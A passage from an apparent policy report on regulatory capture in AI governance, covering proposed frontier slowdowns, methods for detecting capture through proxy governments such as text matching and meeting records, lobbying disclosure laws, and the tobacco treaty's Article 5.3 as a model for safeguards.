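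The GDPR applied to small vendors as well as large ones, so it is an imperfect guide to laws that exempt small developers. But the way concentration rose is still relevant. The increase didn't depend on whether websites asked users for consent, so the websites' own choices probably caused it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors because they offer better products or seem less likely to cause legal trouble. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published safety plan and an outside auditor, even if the law lets smaller developers do without them. The exemption would then save a small developer money but wouldn't win it the hospital's business.

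### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the industry should improve its most capable models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to what employees have. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right.

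There are good reasons to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. Competition law normally forbids companies from agreeing to limit production, because such agreements tend to raise prices. If leading AI developers slowed down together, they could spend less on research and sell their current models for longer. They would probably need a government's approval to make such an agreement legally, and the government might then have to decide how quickly newcomers could advance.

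How much the leaders would gain depends on the agreement. Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead of a smaller one, and both normally advance at the same speed.

- If the agreement halves the speed of both, the smaller company needs 24 months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's advantage at that level lasts twice as long.
- If only the leader halves its speed, the smaller company catches up in two years.
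- If nobody may go beyond the leader's present level, the smaller company catches up in one year.

A slowdown would help the leading companies most if it also held back their followers, but a fixed ceiling would help the followers. An agreement that decided who could train advanced models at all could protect the leaders even more than slowing every company equally.

The main defence of coordination is that a developer might sincerely believe progress is too fast but be unable to slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that paused by itself could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A sincere developer would therefore ask for limits on its rivals, just as a company trying to block competitors would. Amodei also acknowledged that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

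The companies' finances don't settle the question either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that investors providing this much money are betting on speed and won't let the companies slow down. But investors might accept a slower pace if it protected the value of what Anthropic had already built.

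Developers would give better evidence that their requests for rules are sincere if they accepted burdens without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is a start, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that independent evaluators can examine a model and issue warnings but can't stop it. A developer that supported a ceiling, or gave an outsider the power to stop its training, would take a much greater commercial risk, and its request for rules would be easier to believe.

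### Experts worried more about weak rules

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Most also didn't think American policy on general-purpose AI already reflected capture, although many were concerned about the industry's influence. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them saw little danger of it at the time.

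One of the two experts said that developers weren't yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't succeeded commercially. That reason no longer applies to the leading companies. The other said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument at the frontier, where a $10 million safety plan would add only 1 per cent to a new competitor's $1 billion training bill. It doesn't apply to cheaper models or to a licence that an agency can refuse. The sample was also small, and the researchers found some of the experts through referrals.

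In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how companies can use safety to argue for weaker oversight. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to support these voluntary promises, but the science of testing as too new to support strict laws. Amodei wrote in response to SB 1047 that the "nascency" of this science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Companies and governments then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary promises more credible while legislation is delayed.

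Yew and Judge make a similar point about open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Google asked the EU to exclude it from the AI Act, citing innovation, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. This gives companies a reason to call their models open-source even if they reveal little about how they trained them.

Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques are useless or that the companies' stated reasons are false. Testing may be immature, and a law requiring everyone to use a bad test could do harm. But immature tests are also a weak basis for relying on voluntary promises, and a legislature can deal with the problem by letting a regulator update the tests. The White House accord looks more like the danger Yew and Judge describe than an attempt to shut out competitors, because it lets companies show they take safety seriously while nobody can enforce their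 promises in court.

There is less evidence that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in formal consultations. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related federal rule proposals and requests for information. Comparing comments of the same length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law. They conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through information. Their study doesn't measure what companies tell officials at private meetings and dinners, which Wei and colleagues' interviewees described as part of AI lobbying.

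### When the accusation is itself lobbying

Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially those that serve the accuser's interests. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, which later donated to Leading the Future. A company or investor can use the accusation to oppose a safety law while appearing to defend small businesses against large ones.

Sacks accused Anthropic two months before Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and his argument supported that policy. He may still be right, since someone who invests in start-ups has reason to notice real barriers as well as to exaggerate them. Anthropic should face the same scepticism, because it may profit from rules it sincerely believes in.

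Dickinson also fears that laws written for new technologies will entrench large companies, and would instead rely mainly on general law, such as liability for causing harm. General law formally treats companies equally, but a large developer can survive a lawsuit that would ruin a small one.

The R Street Institute prefers private governance, in which competing organisations set and enforce standards. It cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples of businesses that must keep customers' trust. Yew and Judge cite credit-rating agencies as a warning. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' own bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to rate them generously. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor gives the auditor the same incentive.

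Critics mainly concerned about small companies could also ask for higher thresholds, simpler paperwork or more time to comply. California's frontier law already exempted small companies from its main duties when Sacks made his accusation. His complaint about start-ups fits Colorado's original law much better, because that law also covered small employers.

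## How to recognise capture through another government

When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he pointed to the company's possible motive and to rules it had supported. Carpenter and Moss would want much more evidence than that. In their example, neighbours hear a father and son arguing bitterly days before the father is murdered. The argument gives the police reason to question the son, but it wouldn't be enough to justify convicting him.

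### What a claim of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted deliberately to cause the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

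The account of the public interest can be controversial, but it has to be testable. "Heaters should be safe" is too vague to test, but fire statistics could disprove "Country B's heater rule serves the public if it prevents more harm from fires than it adds to prices". Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure the public interest by what voters and their representatives repeatedly choose or by cost-benefit analysis. The two measures can give different results, for example if voters want a safety test that costs more than it saves.

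Showing that capture changed policy requires comparing the policy with what would have happened otherwise. The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) points out that arguments about capture always depend on such a counterfactual, which is hard to establish.

Very few cases meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest in the United States. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies generally used their discretion in favour of the industries they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss find only incomplete proof that the airlines' own actions caused the board's policy. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding".

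A standard this high will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common than missed ones. The standard is reasonable for a scholar who wants to call an agency captured. But an official deciding whether to look more closely at a foreign ministry's letter can act on much weaker evidence, since a mistake would waste only a few hours' work.

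### Signs that prove little

A company's gain from a decision is poor evidence that the company caused it. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Stigler had encouraged this search by telling researchers to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. In 1992, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a workplace limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support for the limit or the difficulty of changing American law could explain the same facts.

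Agreement between a government and a company is also weak evidence of capture. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists several other reasons why policy may match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing their constituents, or giving reasonable weight to something else about the firms, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. These explanations are especially plausible for a proxy government, because the company's workers and shareholders are often among the people it represents.

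A meeting shows only that a company had an opportunity to influence a government. Trade ministries routinely meet exporters, so a meeting is nearly as likely whether or not the company caused anything. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that the heater company caused country A's ministry to object to country B's rule, and then learns that the company and the ministry met beforehand. If ministries meet the company in 90 per cent of cases where it causes an objection and in 75 per cent of cases where it doesn't, the meeting should raise her estimate only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

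### Five questions for two links

When a company works through another government, an investigator has to show both that the company influenced the proxy and that the proxy influenced the target. Five questions cover both links and the harm to the public:

1. Did the company want this before the government did?
2. Was there contact between them?
3. Does the government's demand match the company's in details that the government's general policy doesn't explain?
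4. Did the target regulator change the rule in response?
5. Did the change depart from the rule's purpose?

If country A's ministry opposed the heater rule before the company had heard of it, the company can't have given the ministry the idea. The investigator should find out when the ministry first objected to this specific rule, because a ministry that has always disliked duplicate testing may still have learned of the rule from the company. Evidence that the company asked first doesn't prove that it gave the government the idea either, because companies often ask for what they expect a government to welcome. OpenAI, for example, made its 2025 proposal for relief from state rules after the White House had asked for ideas.

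A company can contact a government through a trade association, a law firm or a former minister, so a missing record is weak evidence that there was no contact. A government can also help a company that never asked, in which case there may be no contact to find.

Matching details are usually the best evidence that a company influenced its proxy. Suppose the ministry asks country B to exempt heaters with a certain ceramic valve, which only this company makes. A general dislike of foreign testing rules wouldn't explain that request. If such a detail appears in 40 per cent of objections that a company caused and 2 per cent of those it didn't, finding one raises the probability that the company caused the objection from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. The ministry could have another reason to mention the valve, such as its own laboratory's tests, so the investigator should ask whether it does.

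It is harder to show that the target changed its rule because of the proxy. The EU's shoe duties ended after China complained to the WTO, for instance, but they expired before the panel reported. One test is to compare the provisions that the proxy attacked with those it left alone. If country B's authority weakens seven of the ten provisions that the ministry opposed and one of the ten that it ignored, pressure is a plausible explanation. However, the ministry may have opposed provisions that were badly drafted and likely to change anyway. The authority's internal drafts and emails can help distinguish these explanations.

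To judge whether the change departed from the rule's purpose, the investigator needs an account of the public interest like the one Carpenter and Moss require. The text of the law is a sensible place to start, because the legislature often states there whom it meant to protect.

Capture through another government is harder to prove than any single step in it, because every step must be true. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the company caused the ministry's objection. If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the objection changed the rule, and if the rule changed, a 50 per cent chance that the change harmed households. The chance that all three are true is only 24 per cent, although none looks unlikely alone. It is therefore much easier to show that a government acted as a proxy, which requires only the first step, than to show that it helped a company capture a regulator.

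Matching details can still support a claim of capture when there is no recorded contact. But if the target didn't change its rule, delay it or enforce it less strictly, there was at most an attempt at capture, however much the company did.

### Copied text

In text matching, researchers look for long runs of words shared by a company's paper and an official document. They ignore stock legal phrases such as "undue administrative burden", which two people might write independently, and look for unusual sentences, which two people are very unlikely to write independently. They also check which document came first.

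The method became well known in Brussels in 2013, when the European Parliament was considering the law that became the GDPR. According to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed striking similarities between members' proposed amendments and lobbying papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. Campaigners collected the matches on a website called LobbyPlag.

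Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) reports that the website found lobbyists' content in 25.45 per cent of the amendments by the British member Malcolm Harbour, 23.64 per cent of those by his compatriot Sajjad Karim and 22.73 per cent of those by a third British member, Giles Chichester. EUobserver reports that, in the lobbying papers, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation wanted companies to choose whether to appoint a data protection supervisor, which the draft law required. Amazon and eBay wanted to delete a paragraph that would have stopped firms from using people's data without properly established consent.

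Matches like these are strong evidence that a lobbyist's words reached a politician. They don't show that the politician would otherwise have proposed something different, since a member who already wanted lighter rules might copy convenient wording. Privacy International adds that members often couldn't remember their own amendments, which suggests some had thought little about them.

The typical error is to assume that copied text had an effect. Hastings (2013) reported the findings under the headline *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*, but there was no new law yet. Agence Europe's *Industry scores data protection points at EP* reported that the matches were in amendments from the internal market committee, while the civil liberties committee was in charge of the bill. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the internal market committee then adopted some of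 the copied amendments in its opinion. This was a success for the lobbyists, but the opinion was only advice to the civil liberties committee. The GDPR didn't become law until 2016, and its final text still requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer.

Measuring the percentage of amendments that were copied also gives a trivial change the same weight as the deletion of a right. Text matching also misses paraphrasing, which language models have made very easy.

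Researchers could use text matching to look for proxy governments if they had the governments' negotiating documents. For example, they could compare the "Meta's suggestion" column in Meta's 134-page paper on the AI Act with what each member state later proposed. They would need to check for common sources, because a ministry and a company may both have copied from the same trade association.

### Records of meetings and leaked documents

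Meeting registers and lobbying disclosures can show who had access and when, but rarely what anyone said. For example, Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries in 2023 show that the company was in contact with the government in the months before Germany opposed rules for foundation models, but not that the ministers learned anything new.

The number of meetings and the amount spent are poor measures of a company's influence, though people who use these records often treat them as such. Companies lobby hardest when they have a lot to lose, including when they are losing. The amounts may also cover unrelated subjects, as they did in Ryu and Stone's study of WTO disputes. The records are more useful when they can be matched to a specific change in a government's position. If a ministry reversed its view within days of a meeting, and nothing else relevant had happened,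 the meeting may well have caused the change. It also helps to know whom else the ministry met, since access can't explain a company's success if its opponents had just as much.

Leaks and releases under open-records laws can reveal what a company asked for. The emails behind the Devon letter contain both the company's draft and the state's final version, so readers can see how little the state changed, which a meeting register could not have shown.

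Even a genuine document can give a false impression on its own. Carpenter and Moss complain that early scholars of capture relied on especially juicy documents such as Olney's letter. People who leak or publish documents also tend to choose those that help their case. If someone had leaked only BAE's 2005 request to end the bribery investigation, readers might have concluded that the request succeeded, and would have missed the later Saudi threat.

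Secondhand accounts of a leak are even less reliable than the leak itself. For example, press reports differed on how much the US Mission demanded in its letter about the Code of Practice, so its demands are hard to compare with what companies had asked for.

### Comments on proposed rules

American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they adopt a rule, and they publish most of what they receive. This gives researchers a large public record of what companies, governments and others told a regulator.

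Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence than most other groups in comments on AI policy. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested it against comments they had marked by hand. The model found about 90 per cent of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82 per cent of the sentences it selected did cite one. They then compared types of commenter, allowing for comment length and for differences between organisations and between proposals.

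In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations. If so, a researcher who reads only the companies' comments will miss much of the industry's case.

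They also found that just 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all the citations in which organisations cited their own work. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society organisations, so businesses aren't the only ones that do this.

Comment analysis shows what people told a regulator in public, but not whether it made any difference. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this, partly because many of the proposals they studied haven't led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, so even an agency's reply to a comment can give a false impression of its influence. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Tran and colleagues also cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that well-resourced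 commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

The most useful comparison for identifying a proxy government would be between its comment and the company's comment on the same proposal. If a state's attorney general repeats a company's unusual estimate without citing a source, researchers have good reason to request the emails between the attorney general and the company.

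### Share prices and secret coups

Share prices can show who expects to gain from a government's decision, even a secret one. Researchers estimate how much a company's shares should have moved, given the movement of the whole market. The abnormal return is the actual movement minus this estimate. If the shares should have risen by 1 per cent but rose by 4, the abnormal return is 3 per cent.

*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) applies this method to coups that the United States supported. It examines how the share prices of multinational companies moved when American officials authorised a coup in top-secret decisions. These companies had lost some of their property to nationalisation and stood to gain from a change of government.

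For a fully nationalised company, the average abnormal return was 9 per cent over four days and more than 13 per cent over sixteen. The secret authorisations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups themselves. American operations against Cuba, which were widely publicised and badly executed, had no such effect. Dube and colleagues conclude that the other price rises reflected credible private information, so somebody who knew of the plans was probably trading on that knowledge or passing it on.

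Their results are good evidence that investors expected companies to benefit and that secrets had leaked, but they don't show that any company asked for a coup. The United States might have authorised the same coups for strategic reasons, and an official or a broker could have traded on the secret without the company's knowledge. Treating the price rise as proof of a request would repeat the error that Noll described.

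The method is also hard to apply to most disputes over AI rules. Share prices react only to news, so a decision worth 10 per cent of a company's value raises the price by 3 per cent if investors already thought it 70 per cent likely. Effects are also harder to detect in large companies. The €890 million fine that the Commission imposed on Google in July 2026 would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the value of a company worth €1 trillion, so researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of reversing it from an ordinary day's trading. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had no publicly traded shares in 2023.

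### Counting signs of capture in the news

An essay in ProMarket suggests that agencies might resist industry better if researchers had a widely accepted index of capture, but notes that there are no agreed measures and that few qualified people could apply them without bias. The most systematic attempt so far to classify the capture of AI regulation, by Birhane and colleagues, shows how difficult an index would be.

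One study lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The mechanisms include lobbying, private meetings and the revolving door, as well as companies exaggerating what their technology can do. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

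The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built of articles about capture. They chose the other 75 from Reuters coverage of AI policy around three periods, which included the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and international AI summits. The first group contained 79 instances, or about 3.2 per article, and the Reuters group contained 170, or about 2.3 per article.

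The researchers' findings depended heavily on which AI policy news articles they chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, while the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

Two researchers labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on some but not all for 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one researcher had classified a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. The team decided that this label should cover only explicit threats and removed it from that article.

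Discussion probably corrected many mistakes, since some disagreements came from one reader missing a passage. But another pair of researchers might not have reached the same 249 labels, and the low initial agreement suggests that their total might have been noticeably different.

Some of the labels also cover conduct that isn't capture as defined at the start. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may do a lot of harm without influencing anyone who makes or enforces rules. The mechanism called "Government adopting industry framing" is a particular problem for proxy governments because it covers governments that repeat industry's positions or consider only those, and such a government may sincerely share industry's view. An investigator who counted every shared argument as capture would be assuming that industry had influenced the government, which is the main thing the investigator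 needs to establish.

Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Their short summary is easier to misread because it reports 249 "cases fitting capture patterns". An article about a meeting between a minister and a developer could count towards that total even if the minister ignored what the developer said.

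The counts still show which kinds of influence journalists reported in these articles and which arguments appeared alongside them. They can also help investigators decide where to look. For instance, the average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025, which could mean that companies had become more active or that Reuters had begun to cover their activity more closely. The list of mechanisms is probably the most useful part of the study, because investigators can use it to check for less obvious forms of influence, such as a company recruiting small businesses to oppose a rule.

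### Four cases compared

The table applies the five questions to four cases, using the public evidence available by early December 2026. The companies are Devon Energy in the first case, Mistral and Aleph Alpha in the second, Meta and other developers that criticised the Code in the third, and OpenAI and Google in the fourth. "Strong" means that documents or dates nearly settle the answer, "moderate" means that the evidence favours it, and "weak" means that it is only a reasonable guess.

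| Question | Devon letter, 2011 | AI Act fight, 2023 | US Mission letter, 2025 | Preemption order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company want it first? | Yes, strong | Yes, moderate | Yes, weak | Yes, moderate |
| Was there contact? | Yes, strong | Yes, strong | Probably, moderate | Yes, strong |
| Do unexplained details match? | Yes, strong | Partly, moderate | No, weak | Partly, weak |
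| Did the target change in response? | Unknown | Partly, moderate | Mostly no, moderate | Partly, weak |
| Did the change depart from the rule's purpose? | Unknown | Possibly, weak | Unknown | Possibly, weak |

None of the four cases meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Devon letter has by far the best evidence that a company influenced its proxy, but nothing shows that the letter changed the EPA's estimates. This is probably because of what journalists could obtain. They had the emails between the company and the state, but would have needed the EPA's internal discussions to learn what effect the letter had.

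The fight over the AI Act is the strongest candidate for capture because the evidence on every question at least partly supports that reading. The greatest difficulty is that the Act has two aims. As Birhane and colleagues quote it, the Act is meant both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to ensure "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. Dropping compulsory outside audits may have helped the first aim and harmed the second. To call the result capture, an investigator would have to show that the audits would have prevented enough harm to justify their cost.

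Most press accounts suggest that the US Mission's letter made a much broader demand than the companies' detailed amendments, so the table has a weak "no" for matching details. The Commission went ahead with the Code, although the text changed between April and July. Companies, campaigners and governments had all asked for changes, so there is no good way to tell which of them the drafters followed.

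The preemption order's effect is hard to isolate because the federal government also applied other pressure, such as the White House letter against Utah's bill. Comparing similar bills in states that did and didn't depend heavily on the threatened broadband money could help. If the order worked through funding, legislators in the more dependent states should have abandoned or weakened more of their AI bills after December 2025 than legislators elsewhere.

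## Disclosure rules and safeguards

Journalists used an open-records request to find out who wrote the Devon letter. In other cases too, whether an investigator can answer the five questions depends largely on what companies and governments must disclose.

### What lobbying registers cover

Suppose an American AI developer asks USTR for help opposing a draft European rule, and American diplomats then write to the European Commission. Suppose also that a French developer asks its government to press the US Congress over an American bill. The table shows what the public could learn about each contact.

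| Contact | In a lobbying register? | Available on request? |
|---|---|---|
| American developer to USTR | Usually, if a lobbyist makes it | Partly, since USTR can withhold business secrets |
| American diplomats to the Commission | No | Not if disclosure would harm international relations |
| French embassy to Congress | No | No, because Congress is outside the Freedom of Information Act |
| Lobbying firm hired by France to Congress | Yes | Not needed for the basic facts |

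The first contact falls under the Lobbying Disclosure Act because the developer is trying to change a US government position. The definitions in the US Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act* cover everyone in the Executive Office of the President, which includes USTR. In other departments, they mainly cover senior officials and people in policy-making posts. The developer could therefore talk to most career staff at the Commerce Department without making a "lobbying contact".

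A person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one such contact, and only if lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of their work for the client over three months. A chief executive who worked 60 days in that period could spend 11 of them lobbying without counting as a lobbyist.

The Act also exempts several kinds of communication that matter for trade complaints. Replies to a notice in the Federal Register and petitions that must be made public are exempt, but anyone can read those elsewhere. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are exempt too, and they may never become public. If USTR asks the developer what a European rule would cost, the developer can send a detailed estimate, and it does not count as a lobbying contact. Much of the help that Brutger's interviewees described could be given in such answers.

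The EU's register has a similar exception for answers to direct requests, and it leaves out governments almost entirely. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which sets the register's rules, excludes the public authorities of member states. It also excludes other countries' authorities, including their embassies, unless they act through an intermediary or an office without diplomatic status. Slides by the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) still listed both groups as not covered in November 2025. Each member state decides whether lobbyists must register before approaching its permanent representation, the office that negotiates for it in Brussels.

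The American law also exempts officials, whether they work for a foreign government, a state or a city. Neither contact in the Devon case would have appeared in the federal lobbying register. Devon's lawyers were dealing with a state office, and the Act covers only contacts with federal officials. Pruitt's letter to the EPA was exempt because he wrote it as a public official.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who work in the United States for foreign governments and other foreign interests. The US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* (2023) exempts diplomats, foreign officials and most of their staff while they carry out their recognised duties. The exemption applies only to individuals, not to an office or bureau, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

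If France hired a Washington lobbying firm instead of using its embassy, the firm would normally have to register as a foreign agent. It would also have to declare that status whenever it gave Congress political material on France's behalf, and hand over its latest registration statement before testifying to a committee. If the French developer hired the firm itself, the firm could register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead.

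These laws therefore reveal hired lobbyists but not diplomats, and a government with a well-staffed embassy doesn't need to hire lobbyists. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the two American laws were examples of effective and strictly enforced transparency rules, which may be true for the people they cover.

There are good reasons for exempting diplomats. They need to speak frankly, and everybody already knows whom an ambassador works for. But the regulator can't tell from an ambassador's title which company asked for the meeting. The EU institutions could publish more without changing the register, because each may adopt other transparency policies under the 2021 agreement. The Commission could, for example, list every government that comments on a draft code.

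### When governments can withhold documents

People in the EU can ask the Commission for documents it has received, including letters from foreign governments. But *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires the Commission to refuse if disclosure would undermine international relations. The Commission must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. That exception does not apply to international relations, so a developer's letter may be easier to obtain than an embassy's letter making the same argument.

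Before withholding an embassy's letter, the Commission has to consider whether releasing it would do harm, and it must release any part that no exception covers. But the EU's top court has given the institutions a "margin of appreciation", or room for judgement, in assessing that harm, according to a case-law summary by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. This exception can last up to 30 years, by which time the rule in dispute will probably be obsolete.

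National governments have less protection from disclosure when they propose changes to EU laws. In *Case C-280/11 P, Council of the European Union v. Access Info Europe*, decided in October 2013, the Council lost its attempt to conceal which governments had proposed which amendments. Researchers can use documents that identify the governments to compare a government's wording with a company's, but only if the government made its proposal in writing.

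American agencies can withhold information that officials have properly classified to protect defence or foreign policy. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, the order governing classification presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes harm. The guide also cites a 2016 ruling on trade negotiations that let the Office of the US Trade Representative withhold draft American proposals on these grounds, but not proposals from the private sector.

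A researcher would need both sets of proposals to see whether USTR had adopted a company's text, because the company's proposal shows only what the company wanted. That proposal may also be unavailable, because a separate exemption covers trade secrets and confidential business information, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 4* explains.

### The tobacco treaty's stricter rule

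The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which has been in force since 2005 and has more than 180 members, goes beyond disclosure. Article 5.3 requires members to protect their tobacco control policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law.

In 2008 the members adopted guidelines on how to do this. They start from the premise that the industry's interests and public health are in irreconcilable conflict, and recommend that governments:

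- deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and do so transparently;
- reject partnerships with the industry, voluntary codes offered in place of law, and policies that companies have helped to draft;
- keep industry employees out of national delegations to the treaty's meetings;
- require officials to declare their interests in the industry, and any plans to work for it;
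- treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

Members report on their own progress, and there is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. Campaign groups therefore publish the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index. Local groups use public information to answer questions about their government, such as whether it accepts the industry's help with policy. The answers produce a score out of 100, where a higher score means more interference.

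Scores on the index vary widely, and in the 2023 edition more countries got worse than improved. The Dominican Republic and Switzerland have been among the worst performers, and neither has joined the treaty. But both have important tobacco industries, which could explain their scores and their decision to stay out. A country with active journalists may also look worse than one where nobody reports the meetings. The index shows that interference continues under Article 5.3, but not how much there would have been without the article.

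Article 5.3 also doesn't clearly prohibit a member from attacking another country's health policies on a company's behalf, because it requires each member to protect its own. Ukraine and Honduras were both members when they challenged Australia's plain packaging law at the WTO, reportedly with tobacco companies' support. Under the article's guidelines, however, officials shouldn't accept gifts or services from the industry, which arguably include free legal work.

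In 2013 Britain issued guidance telling its embassies not to approach foreign governments on behalf of the tobacco industry, except where local policies could be considered protectionist or discriminatory. This is the closest existing model for a rule that stops a home government from acting for companies abroad. The exception is reasonable but broad, since companies describe many rules they dislike as discriminatory. In 2017 journalists reported that Britain's high commissioner in Bangladesh had taken up a tax dispute there on behalf of British American Tobacco.

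### Whether Article 5.3 could suit AI

The tobacco treaty's premise doesn't hold for AI. A completely successful tobacco policy would leave the companies with no customers, whereas most AI regulators want people to use the technology safely. Tobacco regulators can also learn about smoking from independent medical research, but AI regulators often depend on developers for information about models that nobody else has been able to examine. Officials who avoided the companies would therefore write worse rules.

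Applying the tobacco guidelines in full to AI would also have ruled out much of current AI policy. Governments couldn't have let developers help shape the EU's Code of Practice, or accepted the White House accord as a substitute for law.

Some of the guidelines would transfer more easily. Officials could keep meeting developers but publish a record of each meeting, including those at trade and defence ministries, which companies can use as a route to the regulator. A government that presses a foreign regulator could name the companies that asked it to. Regulators could also get more of their information, such as details of safety incidents, through legal reporting duties, so that developers can't offer it as a favour. Wei and colleagues recommend such duties as a way to check what companies tell regulators.

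### Safeguards tested on earlier cases

The cases described earlier can't prove that any of the following safeguards works, but they suggest what each would have caught.

A rule requiring officials and legislators to publish any company draft they adopt would have shown the EPA at once that Devon had written Pruitt's letter. It would also have exposed the amendments that members of the European Parliament copied from lobbyists in 2013. Campaigners publicised that copying, which may have helped to keep the requirement for data protection officers in the final law, though other members already supported it. A company could avoid the rule by explaining what it wanted by phone instead of sending a draft.

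Naming the employers of national delegates would take very little effort. On the EU's AI standards committee, it would have shown sooner that people from seven countries had the same line manager. But it wouldn't be enough by itself. Transparency International could already name the registry employees in the Marshall Islands' shipping delegation, and they kept their seats.

Wei and colleagues consider technical expertise inside government an urgent need. The Commission's treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 supports their view, because it took expertise to see that the standard was unsuitable for the AI Act. Who pays the experts also matters, and some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies funding technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This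 may be because they understand AI better or because they have absorbed the industry's outlook. Expertise also doesn't protect a regulator from threats such as tariffs.

Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after leaving government. Cédric O became a cofounder of Mistral 11 months after he stopped being a minister, although France's ethics authority had reportedly forbidden him to lobby former colleagues. A ban on contacting officials doesn't stop a former minister from telling a company whom to contact and what to say, so an effective rule would have to cover such advice and be better enforced. Wei and colleagues heard that American ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older industries, partly because they don't know what different jobs at AI companies involve. But very strict limits would make it harder for governments to hire people who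 understand the technology.

Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence, and one thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Wei and colleagues also recommend giving other groups access while officials are deciding what problem a law should solve, before they draft it. They call their proposals preliminary and designed them to address companies' influence on American policymakers, not governments' pressure on one another.

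### The EU's defence against economic threats

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when a non-EU country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to pressure the EU or a member state into changing a decision. The Council decides by qualified majority whether this is happening. If negotiations then fail, the Commission can respond with measures such as tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts.

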